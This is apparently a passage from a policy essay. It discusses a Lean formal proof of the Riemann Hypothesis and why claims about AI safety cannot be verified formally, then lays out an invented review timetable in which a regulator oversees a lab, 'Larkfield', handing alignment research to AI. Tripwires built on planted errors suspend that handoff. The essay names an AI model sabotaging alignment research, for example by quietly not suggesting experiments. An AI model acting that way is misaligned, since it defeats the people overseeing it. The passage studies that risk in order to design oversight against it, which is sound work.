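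The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the library contained the correct statement of the hypothesis, that Alpöge's code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. One of these programs, nanoda, checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

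Each step of a formal proof either follows the rules or breaks them, whoever wrote it, so people had to trust the proof checkers but not Claude. In 2026, AI systems became very good at finding bugs in those checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's users guard against such bugs by running a proof through several separately written checkers, since a bug in one will probably not be in another. He also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness. Reviewers built from similar AI models lack both safeguards, since they may share flaws and don't come with proofs of correctness.

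Alignment claims fail at the first of the four steps, because nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this model will not sabotage alignment research". The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. A useful statement about sabotage would have to define the term, including the experiments a model chooses not to suggest, and describe every situation the model might meet. Someone would then have to prove that the statement holds for a model made of hundreds of billions of numbers that were set by training, not designed by anyone. No checker for such a claim exists, so reviewers have to rely on tests, samples and judgement, which faster computers do not make conclusive.

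Computers could still verify parts of a safety case, such as whether Larkfield's statistics follow from its data or whether a small piece of software blocks a model's access to its own records. If AI made formal proofs easy enough to produce, the body could require them for every component that allows one. Reviewers could then spend more of the 75 days on whether the model can be trusted.

### A timetable for Larkfield

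Suppose the body is already running in 2027, with resident inspectors at Larkfield. The company applies for the full handoff and asks for stage 2 as a fallback. All the dates are invented.

| Date | Days since filing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2027 | 0 | Larkfield files its safety case. Inspectors record the model's fingerprint. Until a decision, the model may do alignment research only if people choose the experiments and check every result. |
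| 8 September | 7 | The panel confirms that the case defines its main terms and is complete enough to review. |
| 6 October | 35 | Reviewers send Larkfield their objections. The review clock stops. |
| 13 October | 42 | Larkfield replies, and the clock starts again. |
| 22 November | 82 | The panel reports after 75 days on the clock. It finds the full case inadequate but supports stage 2. |
| 6 December | 96 | The board refuses the full handoff and approves stage 2. |
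| 20 December | 110 | The host state's regulator has published no reasons to overrule the refusal, so it takes effect. Stage 2 begins, for 90 days or 3,000 results. |
| 24 January 2028 | 145 | People find only 70 of 100 planted errors, when the agreed minimum is 80. The tripwire suspends the approval, and Larkfield sets aside all results since the last successful test. |
| 31 January | 152 | Inspectors trace the failure to a shortage of checkers. Larkfield adds staff and passes a new test, and the panel lifts the suspension. |
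| 18 February | 170 | Larkfield applies to renew stage 2 and to move it to a newer model. |
| 19 March | 200 | The board renews stage 2 for the old model for another 90 days. |

The newer model differs too much for a 14-day comparison, so it gets a full review, which would end on 3 May at the earliest. Until then, Larkfield has to keep using the old model for alignment research. It could avoid some of the delay by submitting a new model as soon as training ends, before it is sure it wants to use the model, though this would lengthen the review queue.

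A 90-day wait that started on 1 September would end on 30 November, six days before the board decides. The rule that silence counts as refusal covers those six days here, but a national law based on Amodei's proposal should let the agency extend the wait until a pending review ends.

If AI does research at three times human pace, it would do almost a year of human-pace work in the 110 days between filing and the start of stage 2. At ten times human pace, it would do about three years of work. Resident inspectors and AI assistance might cut the panel's 75 days roughly in half, but the two 14-day periods for the board and the regulator are already short.

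Beyond that point, governments would have to slow the research to a pace that reviewers can follow. Lifland and his colleagues favour capping the computing power that laboratories use for AI research. Such a cap would suit a review body fairly well, because alignment experiments often need little computing power and could continue while capability research slowed. But a cap on Larkfield alone would let its rivals catch up, so the cap would need the same agreement between the United States and China that the review body needs.
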